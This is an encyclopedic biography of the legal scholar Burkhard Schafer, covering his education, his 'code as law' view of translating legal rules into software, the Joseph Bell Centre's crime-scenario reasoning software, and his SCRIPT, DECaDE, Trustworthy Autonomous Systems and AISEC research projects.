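# Burkhard Schafer's Career in Law and Artificial Intelligence

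## Education, posts at Edinburgh and the chair in Computational Legal Theory

Burkhard Schafer is a German scholar of law and computing who has taught at the University of Edinburgh since 1996 and has been its Professor of Computational Legal Theory since 2010. He works on the use of computers in the justice system and on the law that regulates technology, including data protection and copyright. He directs the SCRIPT Centre, Edinburgh Law School's research centre for intellectual property and technology law, and he co-founded the Joseph Bell Centre, which studied reasoning about criminal evidence. He came to law from philosophy and logic, and much of his work concerns how far a computer can represent legal thought.

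### Studies and posts

Burkhard Schafer studied philosophy, law, logic, theoretical linguistics and theory of science at the universities of Mainz, Munich, Florence and Lancaster, according to his University of Edinburgh staff page, *Professor Burkhard Schafer*. Theory of science is the branch of philosophy that examines how the sciences explain things and justify their claims. The page lists a Master of Arts (MA), a Master of Laws (LLM) and a fellowship of the Higher Education Academy (FHEA), a British recognition for university teachers. It does not give the subject or university for either degree.

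Other biographies differ slightly. The University of Graz's *Burkhard Schafer*, Weblaw's *Burkhard Schafer* and a German-language CV hosted by the University of Graz list only Mainz, Munich and Lancaster, leaving out Florence. The biography for a lecture he gave in Brno, Masaryk University's *Trust us for we are Legion* (2025), includes it. The three that omit Florence also give "computer linguistics" or its German equivalent where Edinburgh gives theoretical linguistics. Theoretical linguistics studies the structure of language, while computer linguistics, a neighbouring field, builds computer models of it.

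Schafer described his education in *We can't get rid of human nature*, a Masaryk University interview given after the Brno visit. He started with philosophy and soon found that cognitive science and logic interested him most. His supervisor in Munich told him that anyone who wanted to do theory of science and analyse natural languages needed an applied field to do it in. Most of his friends picked physics or biology. Schafer thought he would never be as good at those, so he picked law and began going to law classes to find out how lawyers work. He still took his first degree in philosophy. He then spent six months at a law school in Scotland, which he enjoyed more than he had expected, took a law degree at Lancaster and started teaching. Weblaw's biography lists degrees in computer linguistics, logic and law, but not philosophy. The two accounts need not conflict, because universities commonly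 teach logic as a branch of philosophy.

According to his German-language CV, Schafer was a lecturer at Edinburgh from 1996 and held the chair from 2010. He gave his inaugural lecture, the public address that traditionally marks a professor's appointment, on 26 March 2018. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Inaugural Lecture of Professor Burkhard Schafer* (2018), the lecture's title began "Who needs flesh and blood(y) lawyers?" and gave its topics as legal AI, rule following and computational creativity.

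### The AI winter

Schafer told Masaryk University that, as a student of philosophy and cognitive science, he was fascinated by the idea of the human brain as a kind of computer. At first he saw law merely as a place to apply that idea, and he only gradually realised that the legal side was what drove him.

In a 2023 interview with the University of Graz, where he held a research fellowship, Schafer called himself a veteran of at least one "AI winter", a period when funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it decline after inflated expectations. There was massive enthusiasm for AI while he was a student, but by the time he entered the labour market the term "AI" had become so toxic that funding and jobs dried up, and entire research groups stopped using it.

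He gave a fuller version in a talk to legal IT managers, which the trade publication Legal IT Insider reported in *AI: Don't believe the hype*. In the 1980s computers had become good at chess, people took chess for the summit of human intelligence, and so they expected machines to take over everything else within two or three years. Researchers in law were aiming at something like a "robo-judge". What they built were expert systems, programs that apply rules which people have written out by hand, and Schafer listed the ways in which these failed:

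- Getting knowledge out of experts and into the machine took so long that by the end the technology or the business had moved on.
- Parliament kept passing new rules. Someone then had to fit each one into a large existing system, often in a programming language that only researchers could write comfortably.
- The systems coped badly with situations that nobody had foreseen, and could not carry what they knew from one field to another.

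Research continued through the AI winter under other names, such as machine learning and information retrieval. In the talk, Schafer credited machine learning with easing the first two problems, because a system that learns from data does not need people to specify everything in advance. He illustrated his complaint about transfer between fields with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which could only play chess. That complaint is now out of date, because a single language model handles legal drafting, programming and translation.

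In the Graz interview, he concluded from all this that young researchers should not tie themselves too closely to one technology. He worried about junior posts with titles like "blockchain and the law" or "the law of Large language models", since the field may have moved on before the project ends. He recommended solid competence in an established legal specialism, to fall back on if technology law shrinks again, and enough history and philosophy to step back from the details. This advice does not rule out work on new technologies, and his own research includes blockchain systems.

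His advice rests on the claim that technologies change quickly but people change slowly, so the problems that technologies create are mostly new variants of old ones. He told Masaryk University that it angers him to hear that law cannot keep up. A court cannot refuse to decide a dispute because no rule exists, so it looks for the closest analogy, if necessary in the Middle Ages or the Roman Empire. This is true of courts, but it only partly answers the complaint that law is slow. People who make that complaint usually want rules that work before harm occurs, whereas a court rules after someone has been harmed and found the money to sue, and the closest analogy may still be a bad one.

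### What the title of the chair means

Schafer chose the name of the chair himself. He told his Graz interviewer that he wanted to combine the two parts of his work that matter most to him. The first, *legal informatics* (in German, *Rechtsinformatik*), is the use of computer technology in the justice system and in legal services, such as a program that searches case law or one that helps a detective weigh explanations of a death. The second, *technology law*, is the law that regulates technology, including data protection, intellectual property and electronic commerce.

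He regards the overlap between the two as the interesting part, and legal theory as what connects them. On his staff page, he describes their common problem as how law, understood as a system, can communicate with systems outside it. He calls the attempt to answer this question *computational legal theory*. It covers the scope and limits of representing legal thought in a computer, and how technology changes legal ideas such as responsibility, liability, harm and personhood.

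In the Graz interview, Schafer explains why people who build or regulate software need a theory of law. He starts from two old questions of jurisprudence: what people know when they know the law, and what a just society is and what anyone may expect of a good justice system. He argues that nobody can judge whether a legal program gives the right answer without answering the first question, or whether using it does more good than harm without some vision of a just society. In his view, every application of legal technology strengthens some aspects of justice and silences others.

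Lex Machina, a product Schafer discussed in his talk to the IT managers, illustrates the argument. It uses machine learning on court filings and decisions in patent cases to predict how such cases will end. One theory equates the law with what courts will in fact do, so a correct prediction that a patent holder will lose is also a correct statement of the law. If law is instead a body of reasons that courts ought to follow, the same prediction is only a forecast of the behaviour of judges, who can be wrong. Testing the program's accuracy cannot settle which view of the prediction is correct, because the two theories differ on what the program should be accurate about. Schafer leans towards the view of law as reasons. He told the same audience that in law doing the right thing is not enough, and that lawyers must be able to explain why it was right.

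The question about justice also arises when a program contains only rules written by people. In *Formalising law, or, the return of the Golem* (2023), Schafer argues that putting law into formal terms already involves decisions about values, and that society cannot simply leave those decisions to software developers. He is challenging the view, held by many, that such programs are safer than machine learning because anyone with the training can read their rules.

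### "Code is law" and "code as law"

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase "code is law" famous around the turn of the century. Harvard Magazine published his essay *Code Is Law* on 1 January 2000 and now carries it under the title *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. Lessig argued that the internet's software and hardware regulate what people can do online by determining how easy it is to keep a secret, censor a speaker or find out who someone is.

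Schafer prefers "code *as* law" to "code *is* law". His preferred wording also appears in the subtitle of Diver's *Digisprudence*, a book in a series that he co-edits. In the Graz interview he said that "is" makes regulation by software look inevitable, as if it had been discovered like gravity. He also said that it suggests nothing is lost when software replaces a legal rule, since the two are supposedly identical.

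His alternative borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who analysed social facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Printed paper counts as money because people treat it as money, not because of anything in the paper. In the same way, Schafer holds, code counts as law only if people decide that it should, which may be a good decision in one setting and a very bad one in another. He compares turning law into code to translation. It can always be done, but some of the meaning is lost and the translators add nuances of their own. The task of computational legal theory is then to work out exactly what is lost, so that people can decide when the loss is acceptable.

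A simple rule, not taken from Schafer, shows what he has in mind. A buyer who finds a fault in goods must tell the seller within a reasonable time. A programmer building this rule into a shopping platform cannot easily use the word "reasonable", so writes 14 days instead. The platform counts the days between discovery and complaint, and accepts the complaint if there are 14 or fewer.

If a customer buys fresh fish, notices at once that it is off, and complains on day 13, the platform accepts the complaint, though hardly any judge would. If a factory owner's new machine fails now and then, and the owner spends three weeks on tests to make sure the machine is at fault, the platform rejects the complaint, though a judge might well think the three weeks sensible. A judge applying the word "reasonable" had to consider the goods, the people and the circumstances, whereas the platform only counts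 the days.

The reasons for the decision are also lost. A judge who allows three weeks has to explain why, the seller can challenge that explanation on appeal, and a later court can extend it to a case nobody had thought of. The platform only produces a difference between two dates. The programmer has also had to add details that the rule never contained, such as whether the period starts when the buyer saw the fault or when a careful buyer would have seen it, and whether a complaint at midnight is dated by the buyer's time zone or the seller's. These are the programmer's own interpretations, and each will decide somebody's case.

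Even rules with numbers in them can be hard to formalise. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a road transport regulation meant for automatic enforcement, of the kind that applies to tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. Such a law should be unambiguous, but the researchers found that parts of this one were ambiguous when they tried to restate it in logic.

The buyer also loses a way to contest a bad outcome. Under the written rule, the factory owner can send the complaint late and argue about it afterwards, but if the platform removes the complaint button on day 15, the owner can't send it at all. Code can remove the room people have to interpret a rule and to disobey it. *Computational legalism*, from the research project COHUBICOL, notes with reference to a 2007 work by Schafer and Zenon Bańkowski that people have some of this room under written rules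 even in the most tyrannical state.

The fixed 14-day period can still be a reasonable choice, because buyers and sellers know where they stand, nobody has to pay a lawyer, and the platform treats everyone alike. Legislatures often choose fixed periods for the same reasons, so the law can lose flexibility this way without computers. But a legislature makes that trade-off in public and answers for it, while a programmer may make it without noticing. This fits Schafer's position rather well, since he objects to hiding the choice.

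Lessig has a good reply, however. He uses the phrase to describe how software constrains people, without approving of the constraint, and in his essay he presents code as a threat to liberty. He writes that "the code is not fixed", and that no thought is more dangerous to liberty online than faith in a freedom guaranteed by code. One of his examples is a system for proving one's age on a website. Its designers can let users prove that they are adults without revealing anything else, or they can make every check disclose name, address and occupation as well. He insists that people write the code, and that the only open question is whether the public has a say in what they write.

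Schafer and Lessig disagree less about inevitability than their slogans suggest, and Schafer allows that the implication was probably unintentional. His reading has some support in *The Code Is the Law*, where Lessig (1999) wrote of regulation by commercial software that "it already does, and nothing can stop it". But this treats as settled only that code regulates, and how it does so remains a choice.

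The remaining disagreement is about the word "law". Lessig uses it for whatever governs behaviour, so he can demand that people test software against constitutional values as they would test an act of Congress. Schafer reserves it for what people have accepted as law, and can therefore say that a given piece of software has no claim to that status. Lessig's usage doesn't account for what is lost when legal rules are translated into code, because it applies whether or not the code matches any legal rule. Schafer's depends on a decision that often never takes place, and the complaint button disappears on day 15 whether or not anyone has agreed to count the platform's code as law.

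## Computer reasoning about criminal evidence at the Joseph Bell Centre

The Joseph Bell Centre for Forensic Statistics and Legal Reasoning studied how investigators and courts reason about the facts of a case, rather than the rules they apply to it. It was named after the Edinburgh surgeon whose diagnostic skill helped to inspire Sherlock Holmes. According to the centre's web page, *Centre for Forensic Statistics and Legal Reasoning*, it began work on 1 March 2001 and drew on statistics, law and artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh and Glasgow Caledonian University. Its partner was the forensic science laboratory of Lothian and Borders Police. In an interview with de Carvalho in *Member Profiles*, Colin Aitken, one of the statisticians involved, names the Scottish Funding Council as the funder and dates the founding to 2000, which is consistent with the web page if the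 funding came before the staff.

The founders worried that misread forensic evidence could waste police time on unnecessary tests and lead to appeals. At worst, prosecutors could charge someone on "positive" evidence without properly considering "negative" evidence, such as the absence of a trace that the culprit should have left.

The first staff list includes Schafer, the statisticians Aitken and David Lucy, the legal theorist Zenon Bańkowski, John Kingston, Michael Bromby, Patricia McKellar and Moira MacMillan. Schafer was a founding member and a director, according to the CV hosted by the University of Graz, and worked closely with prosecutors, police and defence lawyers on the use of AI in criminal cases.

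### Why investigators settle too early

Much of Schafer's work on evidence was with Jeroen Keppens, a computer scientist then at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth. Their paper *Knowledge Based Crime Scenario Modelling* (2006) starts from a series of British miscarriages of justice that came to light around the end of the 1980s, including those of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six. Studies of such cases repeatedly found that the police had decided early on who was guilty, then built a case against that person instead of finding out what had happened.

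Keppens and Schafer accept that detectives need a working theory, but see a problem when they form one hastily and keep it despite strong contrary evidence. People generally prefer information that confirms what they already believe, and police forces make this worse by treating a conviction as the sign of a solved case. Keppens and Schafer argue that software is free of both influences. This is true of its calculations, but the experts who write its rules may share the habits of the detectives who use it.

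### How the software builds rival scenarios

The software uses *abductive reasoning*, which means inferring hypotheses that could explain the observed facts. Doctors reason this way when they infer possible diseases from symptoms. The researchers took inspiration from programs that diagnose faults in machines.

Schafer and Keppens (2007), in *Legal LEGO*, give a simple example. A police officer finds a home owner dead on the floor of a second-floor flat, with injuries that fit a blow from a blunt instrument. The window is broken and there is a stepladder outside. The officer will probably see a burglary that went wrong. The software is meant to find the other stories that fit, in these steps:

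1. The user picks the known evidence from menus. The program separates evidence, which needs an explanation, from facts that it takes at face value, such as that the medical examiner really is one.
2. The program turns to its stored knowledge. This contains no complete crimes, because serious crimes vary too much for anyone to list them. It contains *scenario fragments*, small rules about causes and effects that recur in many cases. One of them links asphyxiation to petechiae, small red or purple spots on the eyes or skin, whether the death was a suicide, a murder or an accident.
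3. Working backwards, the program looks for fragments whose effects match the evidence, adds their causes, then looks for the causes of those causes. For the flat, it should come up with the burglar, but also with an owner who was doing repairs when the ladder collapsed. He hit the floor and the ladder fell out through the window. In this story the floor is the blunt instrument.
4. Working forwards, the program deduces what else each story would have left behind. An accident should have left the owner's fingerprints on the ladder, while a burglary might have left a stranger's.
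5. The program marks combinations that cannot both be true, such as suicide by hanging and hanging by somebody else.

Throughout, a component called an assumption-based truth maintenance system records the smallest sets of assumptions that would support each conclusion. The user can therefore see which assumptions a story depends on, such as that the medical examiner made the right diagnosis.

*A scenario-driven decision support system for serious crime investigation* (Shen, Keppens and colleagues, 2007), whose co-authors included Schafer and Aitken, describes a later version that makes a second backward pass after step 4. This pass looks for innocent causes of the traces police might find. For example, gunpowder residue on a suspect's hands is weaker evidence if the suspect is an amateur hunter.

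Keppens and Schafer built a prototype and tried it on an invented case in which a man's body hangs from a rope. The investigator learns of a knife near the body and asks whether it rules out an accident. The program produces a scenario in which the man was engaged in an autoerotic act and had meant to cut the rope with the knife.

### Choosing the next test

At first the program compared scenarios by logic alone. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with an example about an alibi. Smith is dead with a knife in his back, and the police suspect Jones, although Miller could also have done it. If Jones stabbed Smith, he must have been near him at the time. A true alibi therefore refutes the theory that Jones did it, however many fingerprints and threats support it, so the program recommends checking the alibi first.

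Evidence is rarely so decisive. An alibi usually depends on witnesses, who can lie or misremember. In the case of the ladder, finding only the owner's fingerprints seems to refute the burglary, but the burglar may have worn gloves and taken the ladder from the owner's shed. Logic also cannot rank tests that only make a story more or less likely, such as checking Jones's clothes for garden pollen and checking Smith for fibres from Miller's clothes. The police have limited budgets and need to know which test to pay for first.

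Keppens, Shen and Schafer, in *Probabilistic Abductive Computation of Evidence Collection Strategies in Crime Investigation* (2005), therefore added probabilities to the fragments. The program joins them into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of probabilities. It then measures the doubt that remains between the explanations by their *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

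Here p is the probability of each explanation. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain, and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible test, the program calculates the entropy after every result and averages these values, weighting each by how likely that result is. It then recommends the test with the lowest average.

In the example that Shen and colleagues work through, the hanging has a 22% probability of being homicide, 33% of being suicide and 45% of being an accident, which gives an entropy of 1.53 bits. A toxicology test has a 17% chance of finding an anaesthetic, which would lower the entropy to 1.38, and an 83% chance of finding none, which would leave it at 1.51. The average is 1.49, so the test is not expected to help much. (The starting figures for suicide and accident seem to have changed places in print, since the probabilities after the two results average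 out at about 44% for suicide and 33% for accident. The entropy is the same either way.)

If the test finds an anaesthetic, analysing the knot should remove 29% of the remaining doubt, examining the body 19%, searching for a cutting instrument 14%, and looking for signs of earlier hangings 1.5%. Checking the eyes for petechiae should remove none, because all three kinds of death can produce them.

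Keppens and colleagues chose their probabilities arbitrarily, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The papers report no trial with detectives or on the files of real cases, so it remains unknown whether the software would improve an investigation. It may also be too slow, because the time needed to build the scenarios grows exponentially with the length of the longest causal chain. Investigators and forensic scientists gave Keppens and Schafer the impression that real chains are short enough, but the two wrote that confirming this would take a significant number of case studies.

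### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of the strength of a piece of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if one account is true divided by its probability if a rival account is true. A ratio well above 1 supports the first account, a ratio near 0 supports its rival, and a ratio of about 1 does little to favour either. Under a form of Bayes' theorem, multiplying the ratio by the prior odds, meaning the odds before this evidence came in, gives the updated odds of the first account against its rival.

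As an example with invented numbers, suppose fibres like those in Jones's coat are found on Smith's window frame. If Jones climbed in, the probability of finding such fibres is 0.8. If someone else did, it is 0.02, since other people own similar coats. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40. If, based on the other evidence, the odds that it was Jones are 1 to 100, the fibres raise them to 40 × 1/100 = 0.4. That is a probability of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%.

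The fibres make Jones a far more serious suspect, but he still probably wasn't there. Taking the 0.02 to mean a 2% chance that Jones is innocent, when the right figure is about 71%, is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Aitken told de Carvalho that the head of a London barristers' chambers once made this mistake in a meeting and insisted that Aitken was wrong, then conceded the point about five minutes later.

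*Colin Aitken's Home Page* lists a 2018 handbook chapter by Aitken and Schafer on inductive, abductive and probabilistic reasoning. The chapter traces the shared history of probability theory and inductive reasoning in science and law, from the eighteenth century to current disputes over how to interpret and quantify DNA evidence. Induction generalises from observed cases, as when pathologists learn from many bodies that asphyxiation can cause petechiae. Abduction uses that generalisation to propose that asphyxiation explains the petechiae on one body, and probability expresses how strongly to believe that explanation. Schafer and Aitken relate this history to the search for certainty in legal reasoning and to ideals of justice. Neither induction nor abduction guarantees its conclusion, so a court that convicts on such reasoning accepts some risk of error.

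### Missing scenarios and missing data

The scenario software can compare only the stories it can build from its stored fragments. In the network that Shen and colleagues print, a hanging body always results from a death by hanging, which in turn results from suicide, murder by hanging or accident. The network omits the possibility that a killer strangled a man and then hung up his body to fake a suicide, though any detective ought to consider it. The program gives that story a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise, and will never recommend a test for it.

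Keppens and Schafer acknowledge that their sample knowledge base is "by no means complete" and that their way of choosing evidence depends crucially on knowing all the reasonable causes. In *Assumption Based Peg Unification for Crime Scenario Modelling* (2005), they also accept that the limits of formal abductive inference inevitably restrict such programs. Their defence is that the program can recombine fragments, so it can handle a case that nobody foresaw as long as its parts are familiar. This defence is good if the detective would otherwise have considered only one theory, but much weaker if the detective takes the program's list to be complete and stops looking.

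Someone also has to write all the fragments, and Schafer later named this kind of work as one reason the expert systems of the 1980s failed. A current language model can propose alternative explanations without a hand-written store of fragments, but unlike the truth maintenance system, it does not guarantee that it has found every explanation a given set of rules allows.

Forensic scientists have large data sets for DNA, but they must rely on an expert's estimate for the probabilities of many events in a scenario. Shen and colleagues say that analysts can vary the estimates to see whether the answer changes, or build the uncertainty into the model. They concede that exact numbers make vague judgements look more precise than they are, and suggest research on less exact kinds of probability.

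They say that the program is meant to help the police decide what to look for, and that nobody should use its results to evaluate evidence in court, where prior probabilities are a matter for the court itself. They argue that even rough priors can help during an investigation, because inexperienced officers may underestimate how common suicides and accidents are.

Your Expert Witness (2012) reported that an English court quashed a conviction because a footwear expert had calculated the likelihood of a match poorly and explained his reasoning badly. The judge added that experts should not use Bayes' theorem in future unless the underlying figures were "firm". The ruling does not directly affect software used only outside the courtroom, but an investigation determines what evidence a court hears. If a test is ranked last because of a bad estimate and the police never pay for it, the jury will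 not learn what the test would have found.

The program also makes the questionable assumption that different causes of the same effect act independently, which lets it multiply their probabilities. Shen and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The case of Sally Clark, who was wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons, shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Schafer and Keppens explain that the expert evidence against her assumed that cot deaths in one family have no common genetic or environmental cause.

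### Teaching and the end of the centre

Schafer and Keppens thought that Clark's defence lawyers should have exposed this flaw at her trial, and that law schools were failing to teach the necessary skills. They proposed teaching with their software. A student would play the prosecutor, study photographs, forensic reports and witness statements, and decide whether there was a case against anyone. The program would point out explanations the student had missed and supply the results of any further tests the student ordered. They wanted students to practise scientific thinking on concrete cases without first taking a course in mathematics.

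Schafer still gave the Joseph Bell Centre as his address in that 2007 article, but Aitken told de Carvalho that it lasted only about five years, with most of its work in computer science. Aitken wondered whether it had been ahead of its time, or whether three years of initial funding had been too little to establish it. All three of its postdoctoral researchers went on to tenured posts. Other groups, including a Leverhulme centre at the University of Dundee, took up the work it had planned. Schafer organises an annual seminar at Edinburgh Law School that still carries the centre's name.

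## The SCRIPT Centre and its research projects

The SCRIPT Centre has lasted far longer than the Joseph Bell Centre, and it studies the other subject that Schafer's chair covers, the law that regulates technology. According to its own history, the centre opened in 1998 as the Shepherd and Wedderburn Centre for Research in Intellectual Property and Technology, named after the Scottish law firm that sponsored it. On 1 April 2002 it became the Scottish Research Centre for Studies in Intellectual Property and Technology Law, with funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). A second stage of funding ran from 2008 to 2012.

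The original plan was to study intellectual property law and information technology law together, as the two main ways the law controls data. In an online archive of private letters, for example, copyright determines who may copy the letters, while data protection law determines what the archive may do with facts about living people mentioned in them. A lawyer who knew only copyright could approve publication that breaches data protection law.

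SCRIPT also teaches an online master's degree, which started in September 2005, according to its *Research* page. Postgraduates run the centre's journal, *SCRIPTed*, with advice from its members.

The founding co-directors were Lilian Edwards, Graeme Laurie, Hector MacQueen and Charlotte Waelde, all from the law school. Edwards, Schafer and Edina Harbinja later edited *Future Law* (2020), a collection on emerging technology, regulation and ethics. LoveReading's *Books By Lilian Edwards* lists Edwards as Professor of Law, Innovation and Society at Newcastle and Harbinja as senior lecturer in media and privacy law at Aston.

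### Who has directed the centre

On his University of Edinburgh profile, Schafer describes himself as SCRIPT's co-founder and current director. Both descriptions are doubtful.

Schafer is not one of the four founding co-directors. He could have helped to set the centre up, since he had been teaching at Edinburgh for two years when it opened. The German-language CV hosted by the University of Graz also calls him a co-founder, but it places his work at SCRIPT after his work at the Joseph Bell Centre, which began work only in 2001. If that order is right, he can hardly have founded the 1998 centre, though he may have had a part in the 2002 relaunch.

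The evidence that he went on to lead SCRIPT is better. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer to appear at high-profile IT law events* (2016) gives his title as director in February 2016, and its *Professor Burkhard Schafer gives evidence to Law Society of England and Wales* (2018) does the same in August 2018. Only Riseupp's *Distinguished Legal Technology Scholar and AI Ethics Expert* gives dates for the whole period, 2010 to 2021. Riseupp, an online course marketplace, is a weak source, but the 2021 end date fits the law school's statement that his colleague Lachlan Urquhart became SCRIPT's IT law director that year.

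In December 2024 Schafer introduced himself to a House of Lords committee by saying "I was director of the SCRIPT Centre", according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). The transcript contains errors, such as the title professor of "computational theory", and DECaDE, a research centre he worked with, still called him director in its report of the same session. But the past tense agrees with the other dates. His profile lists as current several projects that ended in 2023 or 2024, so it is out of date.

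Edinburgh Law School's *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart* and *Dr Amandine Léonard* list Urquhart and Léonard, a patent lawyer, as co-directors of the centre. Urquhart's page is recent enough to mention a book from November 2026, so Schafer is probably a former director. He may have kept part of the role after 2021, since the centre has had more than one director at a time.

### Creative Informatics

Schafer was a co-investigator on four large projects that brought lawyers together with computer scientists and designers. A co-investigator shares responsibility for a project with the principal investigator, who leads it.

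Creative Informatics ran from November 2018 to June 2024. It gave artists, designers and small firms in Edinburgh and south-east Scotland money, training and advice to develop products that use data. The AHRC was the main funder, through a national programme for the creative industries, with additional funding from the Scottish Funding Council and a regional development deal. The partners were the University of Edinburgh, Edinburgh Napier University, the business incubator Codebase and the network Creative Edinburgh.

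In the Lords transcript, Schafer says that he "was PI" (principal investigator) on this project, but the project's own documents contradict this. *Creative Informatics Research Ethics Overview*, by Elsden, Lechelt and colleagues, lists Chris Speed as principal investigator and Schafer as one of several co-investigators. Design Informatics' *Creative Informatics* names Speed as the first leader and Melissa Terras as his successor. Schafer's own profile also has "Co-I", which sounds enough like "PI" that the stenographer may have misheard him.

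According to Design Informatics, the programme trained 683 people or businesses and helped 136 small and medium-sized firms explore uses of data. It also reports 210 new products, services and experiences, and £7.6 million in further funding and investment. It estimates that the work added £78.5 million to the regional economy, but the programme's economic study is titled *Potential Gross Economic Impacts*, and gross figures normally include whatever the same firms would have achieved without help.

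*Cataloguing Creative Informatics Projects* (Elsden, Lechelt and colleagues, 2021), which Schafer wrote with 16 others, documents the first two years of funded work.

### DECaDE

DECaDE, the Centre for the Decentralised Digital Economy, started in October 2020. Its researchers studied whether people could trade, publish and prove things online without depending on a few large platforms. One of their main tools was the distributed ledger, of which blockchain is the best-known kind. Many computers jointly keep the record, so no single company controls it.

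DECaDE's *Research Outcomes and Impact* (2026) reports £10 million in funding, with £4 million from the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and £6 million from industry. The University of Surrey led DECaDE, with the University of Edinburgh and Digital Catapult, an innovation agency, as partners. John Collomosse of Surrey was principal investigator. Schafer led SCRIPT's part, and Scottish Legal News described his strand as governance and regulation.

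The University of Edinburgh's *DECADE* record gives October 2025 as the end of the five-year project. Schafer's profile, however, lists him as principal investigator of a project with the same start date and public funder that runs to 30 June 2026. The second entry is probably for Edinburgh's share of DECaDE after an extension, which would explain why Schafer, a co-investigator on the national project, appears as principal investigator in his own university's database.

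Schafer was on the team behind *A Token Gesture*, an exhibition about non-fungible tokens (NFTs). An NFT is a unique digital record on a blockchain, often used to certify ownership or authenticity. NFT prices had recently soared, which made it hard to discuss what owning one meant without discussing how much it might sell for, so the team built NFTs that nobody could sell. Passers-by in Edinburgh made a picture using a program written by a local artist, and could then create a token for it on the spot as proof that they had taken part. The 229 participants created 69 tokens.

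If nobody took more than one, about 30% of participants wanted a token with no resale value. That is some evidence that people see a point in digital ownership beyond speculation, but the tokens were free, which makes this a fairly easy test, and people who stop at an exhibition about NFTs are not typical of the public. A lawyer would be more interested in whether something that cannot be transferred counts as property at all. DECaDE later argued to lawmakers that transferability should not be part of the definition of a digital asset.

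Schafer also worked on DECaDE's *Decentralised Service Design Playbook*, a set of workshop exercises developed with the telecoms company Orange. In one exercise, "If This, Then What?", people without technical training use physical pieces to lay out the conditions and consequences of an automated service. The people who will live with an automated rule can therefore object to it before a programmer writes it into code, which addresses a problem that runs through Schafer's work on code as law.

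### Governing autonomous systems

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme was a £33 million UKRI investment in research on machines and software that make decisions with limited human control. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six projects, called nodes, and names Subramanian Ramamoorthy, an Edinburgh roboticist, as leader of the one on governance and regulation. That node received £3.2 million, according to Urquhart's staff page.

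Schafer, Urquhart and the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor were co-investigators. The node started in November 2020 and brought in researchers from Nottingham, Heriot-Watt, Glasgow, King's College London and Sussex. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* gives its end date as 20 April 2024, while the University of Edinburgh's record gives 31 July. Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* lists the Civil Aviation Authority, BAE Systems, Microsoft and NASA's Ames research centre among the node's outside partners.

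Regulators usually examine a finished product, but software that learns may keep changing after approval. Suppose a regulator approves a program that reads eye scans, and the developer retrains it three months later on images from a new camera. The program may now be better on average but worse for some group of patients. Repeating the whole approval after every update would be slow, but a regulator that relied on the original approval would risk missing such a problem.

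The TAS Governance Node aimed to have developers and regulators design the rules and the system together. It planned tools to record how systems fail, so that failures could be investigated, and case studies that followed real systems through an entire regulatory process. Whether joint design can work depends partly on the regulators' independence. A regulator who has helped design a system knows it better than an outsider, but may find it harder to reject.

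The node's publications listed by Design Informatics include *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Urquhart, Glenn McGarry and Andy Crabtree. The paper treats legal requirements as problems for designers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Schafer did not write it, and the public record contains less about his individual contribution to this node than to the other projects.

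### AISEC

AISEC stands for "AI Secure and Explainable by Construction", and the name plays on the first name of Isaac Asimov, whose stories gave robots three built-in laws. The project tried to build legal and safety requirements into AI programs from the start instead of testing for them at the end. Heriot-Watt University led it, with Edinburgh and Strathclyde. Its industrial partners included Amazon, Google and the vehicle engineering firm HORIBA MIRA.

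The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded AISEC, and the University of Edinburgh's records list two grants totalling about £838,000. The project began on 1 September 2020. The university's *AISEC* page gives its end date as 31 August 2023, but another university record gives 31 December 2024, so the funder probably extended it.

According to AISEC, the method is based on *types*. In programming, a type is a label that restricts what a value can be, so that the computer can reject an attempt to add a date to a price. AISEC's researchers wanted types that could express more complex requirements, such as that a car's chosen speed never exceeds 20 miles an hour in a certain zone. A program called a solver then searches for any input that would make the AI system break the requirement. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in the range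 it covered, including those no tester would have thought of.

This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can offer, but it covers only the requirement as written. The solver cannot check whether that requirement matches the law, so AISEC planned development software that both lawyers and engineers could use.

With Yiwei Lu, Urquhart and three others, Schafer wrote *An argumentation and ontology based legal support system for AI vehicle design* (2022), about software to advise designers of self-driving vehicles on the law. An ontology here is a structured description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. Argumentation is a way of modelling reasoning in which one argument can defeat another.

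A British road rule shows why a designer might need both. A driver must not cross a solid white line in the middle of the road. That argument fails if a stationary vehicle is in the way and the road ahead is clear, because the rule then lets the driver cross to pass it. A simple instruction never to cross the line would be easy for a solver to check, but it would leave the car stuck behind a parked lorry. The designer also has to define in the ontology whether a van waiting in a queue of traffic counts as "stationary" before anyone can tell which argument wins.

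### A fourth law of robotics

Schafer had already applied the idea of built-in laws to copyright in "A fourth law of robotics?", published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2015 and written with David Komuves, Jesus Manuel Niebla Zatarain and Laurence Diver, the author of *Digisprudence*. Asimov's three laws require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself. "A fourth law of robotics?" considers a further duty to respect copyright, for machines that help people create works. Jon Bing, a Norwegian pioneer of computing and law who also wrote science fiction, inspired the article. Weblaw's biography also lists Schafer in the management group of CREATe, a research network on the future of copyright in the digital economy.

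To see what such a duty would involve, imagine a program that helps an illustrator to make collages from pictures it finds online. (The example and the points of law that follow are not taken from the article.) Before using a picture, the program would need to work out:

1. whether copyright still protects the picture, which in Britain usually depends on whether its author died more than 70 years ago;
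2. whether the owner has given permission, and for which uses;
3. if there is no permission, whether the collage takes a "substantial part" of the picture;
4. if it does, whether an exception applies, such as the one for parody.

The program may fail at the start because it lacks the facts it needs. Copyright arises automatically when somebody creates a work, so no complete register exists, and many pictures circulate without their author's name.

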